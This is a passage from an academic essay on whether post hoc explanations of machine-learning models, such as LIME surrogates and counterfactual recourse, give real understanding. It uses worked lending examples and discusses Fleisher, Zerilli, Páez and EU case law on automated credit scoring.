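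Babic and Cohen extended the charge in a 2023 law article, with a hypothetical law school that uses a model to choose its students. Nicholson Price reviewed the article on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss new work they admire. By Price's account, Babic and Cohen call post hoc explanations "insincere" because they give reasons the system might have used, with no guarantee that it did use them. They trace three harms to this:

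- People can't tell what to change. A prisoner whom a parole board turns down for a merely plausible reason doesn't know how to do better next time.
- People lose trust. Applicants who compare notes may find that the same system has given them different rules.
- Nobody can judge the real rule. An explanation that doesn't reliably reflect the rule can't show whether it is racist or sexist.

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu have since restated the charge in terms from the philosophy of action. A motivating reason is what moved someone to act, and a normative reason is what counts in favor of the act, whether or not it moved anyone. They argue that a good explanation has to give motivating reasons, and that post hoc methods can't do this.

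But "rationalization" doesn't quite fit. The manager with the résumé story would tell the same story whatever the real motive had been. LIME queries the model thousands of times to produce an explanation, and if the lender raised its debt limit from 10 to 20, LIME's explanation of a decision near that limit would normally change too. Its output is therefore evidence about the model, though imperfect. Babic and colleagues are right that the reasons in a LIME explanation are not *necessarily* the actual ones, but scientists could say the same of most experimental results. It matters more how often the explanation is wrong, and whether it is wrong about something its reader needs.

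### Different from the model, but wrong about what matters?

Two surrogates for the lender's model show how little follows from a mismatch alone.

- Strict surrogate: approve if income ≥ 40 and debt ≤ 10.
- Lax surrogate: approve if income ≥ 40.

The strict one is the earlier surrogate, which leaves out tenure and has a fidelity of 92%. The lax one leaves out both tenure and debt. Among the same 100 applicants, it wrongly predicts approval for the 12 whom the model refuses for having both high debt and short tenure, so its fidelity is 88%.

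Some applicants whom the lender has refused want to know what to change. The strict surrogate's advice always works, because anyone who meets its conditions also meets the model's, but it can ask for too much. It tells an applicant with an income of 35, a debt of 15 and six years in the job to earn 5 more and pay off 5 of debt, when earning 5 more would be enough. The lax surrogate's advice can fail. An applicant with the same income and debt but only two years in the job might follow it, raise their income to 40, and be refused again. The four-point gap in fidelity between the surrogates doesn't show that only the lax one gives advice that can fail.

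So an explanation can differ from the model and still be right about what a particular reader needs. But the strict surrogate can mislead other readers. Suppose the lender's exception for high debts covered members of one ethnic group instead of people with long tenure, with the same numbers. A surrogate that left out the exception would still score 92%, and its advice to refused applicants would still work. But an auditor who relied on it would wrongly conclude that the lender treats all ethnic groups alike. This is Babic and Cohen's third harm, and here their objection is entirely right.

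Their point about applicants comparing explanations is weaker. Suppose one applicant has an income of 60, a debt of 11 and a tenure of one year, and another has the same income, a debt of 30 and a tenure of four and a half years. The first could most easily get a loan by paying off 1 of debt, and the second by waiting six months. A single rule produced both refusals, and both explanations are correct, but they name different factors. The applicants may well suspect that the lender is making things up, and they might trust it less.

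### Fleisher's reconstruction

The philosopher Will Fleisher wrote the most developed reply to the objection, in a 2022 article in the journal *Episteme*. It begins by restating the objection as an argument with three premises:

- **P1.** The explanation is a model that computes a different function from the black box.
- **P2.** The explanation is imperfectly faithful, so it sometimes makes different predictions.
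- **P3.** An explanation that computes a different function and isn't perfectly faithful probably doesn't provide a significant degree of understanding.
- **Conclusion.** Post hoc explanations don't provide a significant degree of understanding.

This version is milder than what the critics wrote, because the charge is that the understanding is too slight to be useful, not that it is fake. Fleisher prefers it because it is easier to defend and would be just as damaging if it succeeded.

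Fleisher accepts P1, since LIME uses a linear formula because the black box isn't linear. P2 also holds, for Rudin's reason that a perfect and readable copy would make the black box unnecessary. The objection to P3 is that it would discredit much of science. The ideal gas law represents molecules as if they exerted no forces on each other, and its predictions are inaccurate, sometimes very inaccurate. It satisfies both conditions in P3, yet a student who learns it understands gases better. The game-theory model of food sharing in vampire bats is even further from the truth, but it can also help people understand how cooperation evolves.

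Fleisher relies on an account of understanding that draws mainly on Potochnik. On this account, someone understands why something happened if they accept an explanation that contains information about the relevant causal patterns and can use that information. One variable is a cause of another if changing it, while holding the rest fixed, changes the other. Debt is a cause of Ana's refusal because lowering it to 10 and changing nothing else gets her approved. An explanation can be right about this even if the formula behind it is nothing like the network's calculation.

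Even if the formula in an explanation is false, the pattern it is used to report has to be real, so a reason that merely sounds sensible isn't enough. Fleisher says that a lender that blames low income for a refusal really based on something else has failed to respect the applicant's right to an explanation.

The reply succeeds against P3 as a general rule, because successful idealizations show that a mismatch doesn't by itself make understanding unlikely. But P3 is a claim about what is probable, and a few successful idealizations can't show that most surrogates succeed. Physicists kept the gas law because it held up over a long period of testing, while a LIME explanation is usually a few seconds old. Fleisher concedes that successful uses of these methods may be fairly rare at present, but concludes that there is no reason in principle to give up on them.

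Failed theories also satisfy the two conditions. The philosopher Juan Durán, whose view Knoks and Raleigh describe, compares typical post hoc explanations to Ptolemy's model of the planets. Planets sometimes seem to reverse direction in the night sky, and Ptolemy accounted for this by having them move in small circles while they traveled around the Earth. The model predicted their positions fairly well, but it was wrong about why they seem to turn back. Anyone who compares LIME to the gas law has to explain why Ptolemy's model isn't the better comparison.

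### Three signs of a good idealization

Fleisher answers that useful idealizations have three benefits, which are also signs that a misrepresentation is an idealization and not just a mistake. On this view, LIME has all three.

The first benefit is simplification. A person could work through a LIME formula with pen and paper, and LIME can present the result as a bar chart. Fleisher admits that simplicity alone is weak evidence, since anybody can invent a simple model that is obviously false.

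Idealizations also show what makes no difference. The gas law sets the forces between molecules to zero, so a physicist knows to ignore them. Similarly, when a Google network labeled a photograph as containing a Labrador, LIME grayed out the parts it ranked as unimportant. This can expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues had a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, and a developer who sees the animal grayed out and the snow left in will know that something is wrong.

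But the comparison with the gas law fails here, because such a signal works only on readers who already know that the assumption is false. Someone looking at a grayed-out patch doesn't know whether the network used it, and will take the gray to mean that it didn't. But LIME caps the length of its explanations, so it may gray out a patch that the network did use. Suppose ten words in a text each raise the probability of "atheism" by 4 percentage points, and the cap is five words. LIME names five of them and gives the other five a weight of zero, although those five together raise the probability by 20 points.

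The third benefit is a focus on the pattern the user cares about. A network contains many regularities, most of them unintelligible or of no interest to an applicant. Applicants want to know which factors led to the decision and how they could get a different one. LIME tests only small changes to the input, so it treats some factors as irrelevant that would matter if they changed enough. Fleisher defends this by arguing that people are more likely to make small changes.

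All three are offered as defeasible evidence, meaning evidence that other facts can outweigh. They are supposed to count in combination with the usual marks of a successful model, such as accurate predictions. Even so, they can't do much to show that any particular explanation is good. Let $G$ mean that an explanation is a good idealization and $S$ that it shows the three signs. By Bayes' rule, seeing the signs changes the odds like this:

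$$\frac{P(G \mid S)}{P(\text{not } G \mid S)} = \frac{P(S \mid G)}{P(S \mid \text{not } G)} \times \frac{P(G)}{P(\text{not } G)}$$

By design, LIME always produces a short formula that is fitted to nearby inputs and gives zero weight to whatever it leaves out. Its good and bad explanations both have these signs, so $P(S \mid G)$ and $P(S \mid \text{not } G)$ are both close to 1, and the signs barely change the odds that an explanation is good. If three in ten LIME explanations of some model are good, then three in ten of those with all the signs are good. The signs are a reason to think that LIME is the right *kind* of thing to provide understanding. Judging whether it has done so in a given case requires other evidence, above all how well the explanation predicts what the model does.

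### Users don't know where a surrogate fails

Knoks and Raleigh agree with Fleisher that a simplified model of a neural network can in principle provide some genuine understanding, but they think the worry about false understanding will remain until someone can say when the simplifications are legitimate. They argue that this is harder for neural networks than for the usual subjects of science. Physicists and economists choose what to leave out of their models, so they have a reasonable idea of how much it matters. Nobody knows, independently of the simplified model, how a neural network turns inputs into outputs, so nobody can say in what respects the model simplifies the network or when the parts it leaves out might become important. Knoks and Raleigh returned to the subject in *Skepticism about Post-hoc Explainability and Idealized Models* (2025), in the *British Journal for the Philosophy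 of Science*.

Theory gives a formula for the gas law's error at any volume, even for containers that nobody has ever filled. No such formula exists for a surrogate. An analyst can compare the surrogate with the model on a sample of inputs, which helps estimate how often they disagree but doesn't give the error on an untested input. Suppose the two agree on all of 3,000 randomly chosen applicants. If they disagreed on a share $p$ of all applicants, the chance of seeing no disagreement would be $(1-p)^{3000}$, which falls below 5% once $p$ exceeds about 0.001. So the analyst can be fairly confident that the surrogate disagrees with the model on fewer than 1 applicant in 1,000.

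That is impressive as an average, but it doesn't show who the exceptions are. Suppose the surrogate is wrong about everyone in some group that makes up 1 in 10,000 applicants. The chance that the sample contains nobody from the group is $0.9999^{3000}$, or about 74%. A lender with a million applicants would then give wrong explanations to 100 people, and the test would probably not have detected the problem. The figures also hold only if future applicants resemble those in the sample.

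A 2023 post on a statistics blog, *explainable ai works but only when we dont need it*, is also pessimistic about guarantees. It says researchers can show that their techniques work in simple settings, where people hardly need explanations. For deep networks with many inputs, where people do need them, the guarantees researchers can offer aren't much use.

Fleisher answers this kind of doubt by arguing that surrogates should have to meet the same standard as other scientific models and no higher one. Scientists can understand bat evolution, subatomic particles and the climate only through imperfect models, and they trust those models because of their predictions and other merits. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, likewise argues that researchers can trust science done with AI without full transparency. Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, accepts post hoc explanations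 as a source of scientific insight only if they are acknowledged to be approximations and undergo rigorous empirical validation.

This is a fair answer to anyone who demands certainty. Physicists also don't always have a complete theory to check an idealization against. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, argue that philosophers have set the standard for such checks too high, and that comparisons that don't fully reverse the idealization can still justify its use. An analyst with a surrogate can make a similar comparison by adding tenure back into the lender's rule and seeing which predictions change.

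But the reply doesn't fully answer Knoks and Raleigh's point, which is about knowing where a model fails, not being certain that it is right. Fleisher says the gas law remains useful partly because the limits within which it works are well understood. By the same standard, a surrogate whose limits nobody has looked for is less useful than the gas law, even if it is just as accurate on average. LIME does warn its user when it can't find a reasonably faithful formula, but that warning also concerns the fit over the neighborhood as a whole.

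### Scientific idealizations generalize, and LIME explains one decision

Scientists accept false assumptions partly because they reveal something common to many cases. The gas law applies to any sufficiently thin gas, and the cooperation model is supposed to show a pattern that covers bacteria and governments. A local surrogate lacks this generality. A LIME explanation of Ana's refusal covers only Ana and imaginary people much like her.

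This doesn't seem fatal, because Potochnik allows causal patterns to be limited in scope, and Ana has little use for a pattern that covers all applicants. On Fleisher's view, the explanation is useful to her because its range is narrow. For instance, it would help her more to hear that a small rise in income would change the decision than to hear that an enormous change in existing loans would.

But someone has to decide which changes count as small. Suppose an analyst makes up variants of Ana, who has a debt of 14 and a tenure of four years, and fits a linear surrogate to the model's decisions about them. The ranges below give two ways to make up the variants, with every value in a range equally likely. Her income varies only between 55 and 65, where it never affects the model's decisions.

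| | Debt varies over | Tenure varies over | Variants approved | Factor the surrogate names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 11 to 17 | 2 to 6 years | 25% | Tenure |
| Version 2 | 6 to 22 | 3.5 to 4.5 years | 25% | Debt |

In version 1, every variant has a debt above 10, so only those with a tenure of at least five years get approved. In version 2, every variant has a tenure below five years, so only those with a debt of 10 or less get approved. Each surrogate correctly identifies the one factor that makes a difference within its range, but the first implies that Ana should wait a year and the second that she should pay off some debt.

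The better version for Ana depends on whether she finds it easier to wait or to pay, and the analyst can't learn that from the model. If the ranges reflect what she can realistically change, the surrogate focuses on the pattern she cares about, as Fleisher says it should. If they are a software default, it focuses on a pattern nobody chose for her. She can't tell which has happened if the explanation doesn't mention the ranges.

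### The target is a program that people can run and replace

The developers of a neural network have every number in it and can run it as often as they like, while biologists have no comparable access to the workings of a bat. This difference supports both sides of the argument.

Claims about causal patterns in a model are unusually easy to test, which helps Fleisher. To find out whether debt made a difference to Ana's refusal, a developer can enter her application again with a lower debt and everything else unchanged. An economist who wants to know whether a tax caused a recession can't rerun the year without the tax. So people do have some independent knowledge of the model, because they can find out what it does with any input they think to try. But they have no way of knowing which inputs to try, and a network that takes a few hundred numbers has far more possible inputs than anyone could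 test.

It helps Rudin's argument that people can replace one program with another. Biologists can't replace the bats they study with simpler ones, so they have to choose between an idealized model and no understanding. But a lender that can't follow its own model can stop using it. Fleisher agrees that there is strong reason to use an interpretable model if it is about as accurate as the black box. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* notes that such models exist for many high-stakes decisions.

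But no short decision tree translates novels or recognizes faces, so Rudin's alternative isn't available for tasks like those. The defense of idealized explanations is strongest there. It is much weaker for credit scoring and similar decisions, because someone may be able to build a readable model that does the job. These are also the decisions people most often want explained.

### What if explanation methods contradict each other?

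Different methods can give different explanations of the same decision. LIME might rank one input as the most important, while a method based on Shapley values ranks another first. Critics see this as a sign that the explanations are made up. Fleisher grants that these disagreements, and the finding that adversaries can manipulate some of the methods, are reasons to doubt whether many current explanations are well supported.

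Some disagreement is harmless, though. The lender's model approves Ben, who has an income of 50, a debt of 5 and a tenure of eight years. His income combined with either his low debt or his long tenure would have been enough. One method scores the three facts by removing each in turn, treating a missing fact as one that fails its threshold, and checking whether the model still approves him. The Shapley method starts with no facts and adds them one at a time, in each of the six possible orders. In each order, it credits the fact that turns refusal into approval, and it then averages the credit across the orders.

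| Fact | Effect of removing it alone | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 1 | 2/3 |
| Debt | 0 | 1/6 |
| Tenure | 0 | 1/6 |

The first method treats debt as irrelevant, and the second gives it a sixth of the credit. Neither method is wrong about the model, or even uses a surrogate. The first shows whether a higher debt alone would have lost Ben the loan, and the second shows how much debt contributes on average across the different orders in which the facts can be added. If Ben is thinking of borrowing more, he should look at the first, which correctly implies that a higher debt wouldn't have lost him this loan.

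Fleisher has worked on the problem in talks since 2022. *Idealization and Explainable AI*, a conference abstract from that year, proposes that different idealizations suit different models and audiences, and that this can guide the choice of method. Physicists choose between contradictory models of the atomic nucleus in much the same way. The Central New York Humanities Corridor's announcement of a 2023 talk, *Explainable AI, Disagreement, and Idealization*, says that resources from the philosophy of science can "partially alleviate" the disagreement.

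"Partially" seems right. The idea accounts for Ben's two scores, and for Ana's two surrogates once someone states their ranges, but not for two explanations meant to answer the same question for the same person. With Burger's surrogates, for example, changing the sampling method produced a second set of weights for the same decision. Both sets served the same purpose, so neither can be defended as the idealization that suits the user. If one implies that paying off some debt would get an applicant approved and the other implies that it wouldn't, one of them is wrong, and the lender can find out which by running the model again with the lower debt.

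## Can an explanation serve people without giving the model's actual reasons?

Fleisher defends surrogates as descriptions of the model, much as the ideal gas law describes gases. Other defenders start from what people want from an explanation. A prisoner denied parole wants to know whether the decision was fair, and a borrower turned down by a bank wants a loan. An explanation that doesn't follow the model's calculation might still be good enough for either of them.

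### Judging a decision by its reasons

When a town council bans tall buildings, residents want to know what the majority had in mind, for instance that it believed tall buildings would spoil the parks and wanted to prevent that. They don't ask for scans of the councillors' brains. Zerilli (2020), in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, uses an example like this to argue that people can often judge a machine's decision in the same way.

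The argument relies on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means predicting something's behavior by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and goals. Someone who assumes a chess program wants to win can guess its next move fairly well without tracing the electrons in its chips. Zerilli applies this to a neural network that scores prisoners for their risk of reoffending. He treats assigning a score as the network's goal. Its "beliefs" are the facts it receives about the prisoner and the generalizations it learned in training, such as "high risk if the offense is above 8 in seriousness and the prisoner is over 21, otherwise low risk". Someone who knows this rule can predict that an 18-year-old with an offense of seriousness 7 will get a low score. Zerilli doesn't claim that the network literally has beliefs.

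On this view, an explanation has to be brief, as reasons in terms of beliefs and goals usually are, and it has to track the model's behavior well enough that people can predict outputs for new inputs significantly better than chance. Zerilli holds that such an explanation can be highly idealized and still be enough, in many cases, for judging whether a decision was justified. When LIME showed that a classifier recognized wolves by the snow behind them, people could reject that reason without knowing anything else about the network.

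Zerilli supports this partly by comparing machines with people. A network that takes over a parole officer's job should have to meet the same standard as the officer, and human brains are as opaque as networks. Zerilli also argues that the two conditions are enough on their own. Brevity lets a person see the point of a decision, and successful predictions are evidence that the factors in the explanation influenced the decision.

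Zerilli does ask for a deeper explanation in some cases:

- The brief explanation predicts badly. If dozens of inputs matter equally, a short list leaves out most of them and a full list is no longer short.
- The system is so simple that it hardly makes decisions at all. People can then expect a full account of how it works.
- The reason makes no sense to an expert. A model might link asthma to recovery from pneumonia, probably because hospitals treat asthmatic patients more aggressively. A doctor who knows only that the model counts asthma as a good sign can't tell whether to believe it.
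- Engineers need to repair or improve the system.

This list misses cases like that of the lender that overlooks high debts only for one ethnic group. A surrogate that leaves this out is brief and correctly predicts 92 of 100 decisions, so it seems to meet both conditions, yet it hides the discrimination from an auditor. Zerilli's condition about prediction would have to require accuracy in the cases that bear on the judgment, as well as on average.

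Zerilli also accepts some explanations that name the wrong factor. If a model scored prisoners by age and criminal history, both correlated with race, an explanation that cited race would be somewhat misleading. Zerilli thinks it would still be valuable if it predicted the scores. The explanation could alert a prisoner's lawyer to a pattern worth investigating. But a lawyer who told a court that the model took race as an input would be wrong, and the other side could easily prove it.

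The comparison with people has a weakness too. Zerilli says that networks trained on labeled examples aren't sophisticated enough to have ulterior motives, whereas a parole officer might secretly stand to gain from a prisoner's release. But a company chooses which explanation of its network to send out, and the company can have ulterior motives.

### Understanding without true statements

Philosophers have traditionally held that an explanation must be true, since otherwise Ptolemy's false account of the planets would count as one. In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Páez (2019) argues that nobody can meet this requirement for a black-box model, so researchers should aim instead for understanding, which doesn't depend entirely on true statements. An engineer can use Newton's physics to understand why a bridge collapsed, even though that physics is strictly false.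 A subway map gets distances and tunnel positions wrong to make the network easier to follow, but it's useless unless it shows the right lines, stations and intersections.

According to Páez, people show that they understand a system by being able to predict its behavior, work out how it would have behaved in other circumstances and bring it into a state they want.

The trouble is that somebody knows how large the falsehoods in these examples are. For a gust of wind at 30 meters per second, Newton's formula for kinetic energy is off by a fraction of about

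$$\frac{3}{4}\,\frac{v^2}{c^2} = \frac{3}{4}\left(\frac{30}{3 \times 10^8}\right)^2 \approx 7.5 \times 10^{-15}$$

where $v$ is the speed of the wind and $c$ the speed of light. No bridge collapses because of an error that small. A mapmaker can likewise compare the map with the tunnels. People who use a surrogate rarely know its errors in this way. Páez largely accepts the point, and asks that surrogates be as faithful to the model as possible and "absolutely transparent about their limitations". So even without a strict requirement of truth, Páez leaves little room for infidelity in practice.

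The premise that a true explanation is impossible also seems too strong, since a statement about a single decision, like the one about Ana's debt, can be exactly true of a black box. But nobody can provide an account of the whole calculation that is both true and understandable to people.

Páez also doesn't think that successful use is enough by itself. People who know only which inputs go with which outputs have what Páez calls functional understanding, and aiming for that means trusting the model "as one trusts a reliable oracle". The model may have learned patterns that won't hold in new data, and past success can't rule this out. To have confidence in the model, people need some grasp of how it works, at least in the region around the decision. This is a demanding standard. LIME learns about models by changing inputs and watching outputs, which Páez says supports only weak generalizations.

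### Doctors who can predict the model

Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, defend the functional understanding that Páez finds insufficient. They quote Páez only to support the point that false representations can help people understand. They argue that clinicians can work well with a diagnostic network without knowing how it reached its answer. A doctor who can predict how the output would change with different patient data has some causal understanding of the system, and can better decide how much weight to give its output. They cite experiments in which explanations helped users make such predictions and helped radiologists overrule wrong answers.

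Doctors can also use an explanation as evidence when they justify a treatment, especially if they know who built the system, how reliable it is and where it tends to fail. Hatherley and colleagues admit that explanations can make people rely on a system too much. They suggest making doctors record their own judgment or wait 30 seconds before seeing the system's advice. They also point out that people rely on human experts' explanations, even though these often don't match how the experts reached their judgments either.

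A critic could accept all this and still object that, if the explanation only helps doctors notice wrong answers, a good confidence score might work as well. Doctors who learn to predict a network's answers at one hospital may also predict them badly at another, which is Páez's worry about functional understanding. The comparison with human experts shows that medicine tolerates a flaw in doctors' explanations, but not that the flaw is harmless.

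This defense also accepts less infidelity than it seems to. Like Zerilli, Hatherley and colleagues give up on reproducing the network's reasoning. But doctors can use an explanation to predict a network only if the explanation is right about what the network will do. Both defenses therefore need explanations to match the model's outputs, at least in the cases people care about, but not the computation behind those outputs.

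Babic and Cohen objected that people can't act on an explanation that doesn't give the model's actual reasons. Hatherley and colleagues imagine a manager who says he rejected a technical upgrade for lack of money, when he really fears for his own role. Staff who found the money would be wasting their time.

### Advice that works but hides the reason

People who want to reverse a decision about them need advice on what they can do, which is called recourse. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the model's output. Counterfactuals became the standard source of recourse after *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) proposed them to help people understand, contest and reverse decisions. A single counterfactual often can't do all three.

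Suppose a lender takes an applicant's yearly income in thousands of dollars, subtracts their debt, and subtracts another 15 if they are under 25. Anyone who scores 30 or more gets a loan. Mia is 22 and has an income of 45 and a debt of 10.

| Mia's application | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| As it is | 45 − 10 − 15 = 20 | Refused |
| With her debt cleared | 45 − 0 − 15 = 30 | Approved |
| With 10 more in income | 55 − 10 − 15 = 30 | Approved |
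| At 25 or older | 45 − 10 − 0 = 35 | Approved |

"Clear your debt and you'll get the loan" is true, and it's useful if Mia can do it. But it leaves out the age penalty. A 25-year-old with the same finances would have got the loan with 5 points to spare. Mia can't tell from the advice that the lender, in effect, requires income to exceed debt by 30 for most people and by 45 for those under 25.

Her debt did make a difference, since clearing it would have reversed the decision, but it wasn't what counted most against her. US credit law is concerned with what counted most. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, note that lenders must disclose "the actual reasons for denial" and may not leave out a principal one. The official guidance gives a method for finding these reasons, although it isn't clear how many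 lenders use it. The lender compares an applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who barely qualified. Suppose those people have an average income of 48 and an average debt of 15, and a fifth of them are under 25.

| Factor | Mia's points | Average of those who just qualified | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 45 | 48 | −3 |
| Debt | −10 | −15 | +5 |
| Age | −15 | −3 | −12 |

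By this method, age is by far the main reason for the refusal. Debt isn't a reason at all, because Mia owes less than the typical person who only just gets a loan, yet the advice is to reduce her debt.

Barocas and colleagues warn that searching for easy changes can hide the fact that a decision depended largely on a trait like race. It can also persuade people that the decision was under their control. Mia might spend a year paying off her debt when she should be filing a complaint. The advice contains nothing false, so no test of its accuracy would reveal the problem.

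Sullivan and Verreault-Julien (2022), in *From Explanation to Recommendation*, conclude that recourse should count as a recommendation, not a kind of explanation. "If you were younger, the loan would have been approved" can explain a decision, but it gives the applicant nothing to do, and useful advice doesn't have to explain the decision. They propose to judge recourse by whether it gives people real options. This standard comes from the capability approach, first developed by the economist Amartya Sen, which looks at what people are actually able to do and be. Earning more may be easier for Mia than clearing her debt, so a good system would offer her both options.

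Calling the letter a recommendation clears up part of the puzzle about fidelity. People don't expect a recommendation to describe how the lender reached its decision, so it only has to be right about which changes would lead to approval. But changing the heading from "Explanation" to "Recommendation" would still leave the age penalty hidden, and Mia needs to know that reason too.

Huang and Grote (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that advice and grounds for complaint usually concern different facts. A person seeking recourse takes the decision as given and looks for something they can change. To contest the decision, they need to know about traits the lender shouldn't have used, which people usually can't change at will. They may also need to test combinations of traits. For example, a hiring model could reject a Black woman and still reject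 her if she were a white woman or a Black man, but accept her if she were a white man. With three such traits there are seven combinations to test, and with ten there are 1,023. Huang and Grote suggest letting people try out a limited number of changes on the model themselves.

That would also make it harder for a company to select whichever true counterfactual suits it, a practice that Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024) criticize in *Explanation Hacking*. They propose that explanations should aim to help people understand why the decision came out as it did. Huang and Grote reply that giving the main reason may still not be enough. An applicant who would have got the job but for his race has grounds to complain even if some other factor mattered more.

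### Advice also has to work in the world

A counterfactual describes what the model would do with a different application, but not how a person could come to have that application. Take the first lender's applicant with an income of 35, a debt of 15 and six years in his job. "Earn 5 more" correctly describes the model, in which high debt doesn't count against an applicant after five years in a job. If his employer gives him a raise, he gets the loan. If he moves to a better-paid job instead, his tenure drops to zero and the lender refuses him again because of his debt. Barocas and colleagues use a similar case to show that an explanation can fail people by leaving out what they mustn't change.

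Time matters as well. If Mia would need three years to clear her debt, doing so wouldn't help her qualify any sooner, since she'll be 25 by then and will qualify even with the debt.

Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues (2020), in *A survey of algorithmic recourse*, therefore distinguish contrastive explanations from consequential recommendations. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026), a later work on the subject, matches these to two questions a rejected borrower might ask: what led to the rejection, and how to improve the chances next time. The usual method for finding counterfactuals looks for the nearest input that the model approves:

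$$x^* = \arg\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{such that } f(x') = \text{approve}$$

Here $x$ is the person's present data and $d$ measures how far a changed version $x'$ is from it. A causal method looks for the cheapest action instead:

$$a^* = \arg\min_{a} \; c(a) \quad \text{such that } f(x_a) = \text{approve}$$

where $c(a)$ is what the action costs the person, and $x_a$ is what their data would be after the action and all its side effects. Working out $x_a$ takes a structural causal model, a set of equations for how some facts about a person depend on others.

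Suppose Mia would use half of any raise to pay off debt. A raise of $r$ would then add $r$ to her income and, after a year, take $r/2$ off her debt, bringing her score to $20 + 1.5r$. She would need a raise of about 6.7, while the usual method would give 10. According to *Setting the Right Expectations* (2023), an advantage of causal methods is that they find smaller changes, which are easier to make.

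These equations describe Mia's life, so the lender can't learn them by studying its model. Advice can be perfectly faithful to the model and still fail. To improve its advice, the lender could collect more information about applicants' health, families and plans, but Barocas and colleagues object that this would invade applicants' privacy in the name of their autonomy.

Advice can also fail for reasons unrelated to the person who receives it. The lender may retrain its model before Mia has cleared her debt, which is why some researchers want the law to treat a counterfactual as a promise. *Your Recourse, My Loss?* (2025) studies another problem, which is that advice can fail because too many people follow it. If an employer with ten interview slots tells a hundred applicants that one more internship would have got them an interview, and they all do one, at least ninety still won't get an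 interview.

### What the law asks for

In Austria, a phone company refused a customer a contract for 10 euros a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on what explanation she is entitled to under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law (case C-203/22). According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable her to understand and challenge the decision.

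The judgment, which the blog datenschutz notizen quotes, requires the company to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" concisely and intelligibly. According to Mondaq's summary, people must be able to understand which of their data the company used and how. A complex formula or an algorithm isn't enough, because most people couldn't follow it. If the company thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it has to give the information to a court or authority, which decides how much the person may see.

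So the Court asks for a simple explanation, but it has to describe the real procedure. It also says that it may be enough to tell people how far different data would have led to a different result, so a counterfactual could qualify. "Clear your debt" probably still wouldn't, because Mia couldn't learn from it that the lender had used her age. "You needed 30 points and scored 20, after losing 10 for debt and 15 for being under 25" probably would, and it is both short and fully faithful. Models with thousands of inputs are harder to explain, and the Court's wording doesn't settle how much an explanation of one may leave out.

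A court-appointed expert in the case had proposed much more, including a list of other consumers whom the firm had scored by the same rules, according to *Explaining Credit Scores*, a commentary on a New York University site. With such a list, Mia could have found the 25-year-olds with the same finances as hers who got loans.

Later cases have partly concerned who has to meet these duties. Austria's data protection authority found that a credit agency can itself be making an automated decision when a company relies on its score. The authority also reprimanded an energy supplier for telling a customer too little about the logic of its automated checks, according to datenschutz notizen. Westphal's *Scope of GDPR curbs on automated credit scoring* reported in November 2025 that a dispute between an Austrian consumer group and an online retailer was going to the Court of Justice to clarify how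 far the rules reach.

### Explanations in scientific discovery

Scientists sometimes train a model to predict something, then explain the model in the hope of learning how the world works. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that even a perfectly faithful explanation isn't enough for this. A reliable model makes predictions that match what happens in the world, and a faithful explanation matches the model. Even when both conditions hold, the model may not work the same way as the thing it predicts.

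Their first example is a set of networks that detected a viral infection from chest X-rays. Explanations correctly showed that the networks relied partly on the markers that tell left from right. The markers were informative only because the infected and healthy patients' images came from different sources. At new hospitals the networks lost about half their performance.

More testing can expose a flaw like that, but not every flaw. The way patients lie or stand for an X-ray might correlate with the diagnosis in every population anyone can test. A network that relied on posture would then pass every test. A faithful explanation would name posture, but it wouldn't show that posture isn't part of the disease.

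A model can be right about every possible input and still work differently from its target, just as the two sorting programs produce the same order by different methods. A faithful explanation of such a model would describe the model's method, not the target's.

Oh and Jin conclude that explanations of reliable models can suggest hypotheses, which scientists then have to support with other theories or experiments. Explanations of models with built-in causal assumptions still depend on outside support, because the assumptions provide it.

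One step in their argument seems too strict. They say that reliability and faithfulness can't justify a true claim about structure, because both could hold equally well if the claim were false. But a patient can also test positive for a disease without having it, and doctors still treat the test as evidence. What matters is how much more likely the evidence is if the claim is true. For a factor $X$ and a reliable model, that is the ratio

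$$\frac{P(\text{model relies on } X \mid X \text{ is a cause in the world})}{P(\text{model relies on } X \mid X \text{ is not a cause})}$$

If this ratio is well above 1, a faithful report that the model relies on $X$ is some evidence that $X$ is a cause. But scientists can't learn the ratio from the model and its explanation. They need experience with similar problems whose causes they already know. Oh and Jin are therefore right that outside evidence is necessary, but it may not have to include a separate test of every hypothesis.

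Their argument also implies that if scientists are going to test a hypothesis independently, it matters little whether it came from a faithful explanation. So a biologist choosing which genes to test next can reasonably prefer the less faithful of the two versions of Shapley values that Chen and colleagues compared.

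## Which simplified explanations omit detail, and which say something false?

The dispute is about explanations that say something false. Nobody in it objects to an explanation just for omitting detail. An abstraction omits detail without saying anything false, whereas an idealization does say something false. The two are easy to confuse in explanations of AI models, because the same short formula can be either, depending on what the reader takes it to mean.

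### A missing interaction

Suppose a model computes

$$f(x, y) = x + y + 5xy$$

and an analyst explains it with the linear surrogate $x + y$. Near (0, 0) the surrogate is accurate. At (0.01, 0.01), for example, the model gives 0.0205 and the surrogate gives 0.02. But at (1, 1) the model gives 7 and the surrogate gives 2.

Dropping the last term, $5xy$, makes the surrogate false as well as less detailed, because leaving a term out of a formula that gives an output for every input amounts to setting that term to zero. In the surrogate, raising $x$ by 1 always adds 1 to the output. In the model, it adds $1 + 5y$, which is 1 when $y$ is 0 and 6 when $y$ is 1. The surrogate therefore wrongly implies that $x$ and $y$ don't interact.

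An explanation can leave the interaction out without denying it:

| Statement about the model | True? |
|---|---|
| The output is $x + y$. | Only if $x$ or $y$ is 0 |
| If $x$ and $y$ are both within 0.1 of zero, the output is $x + y$, give or take 0.05. | Yes |
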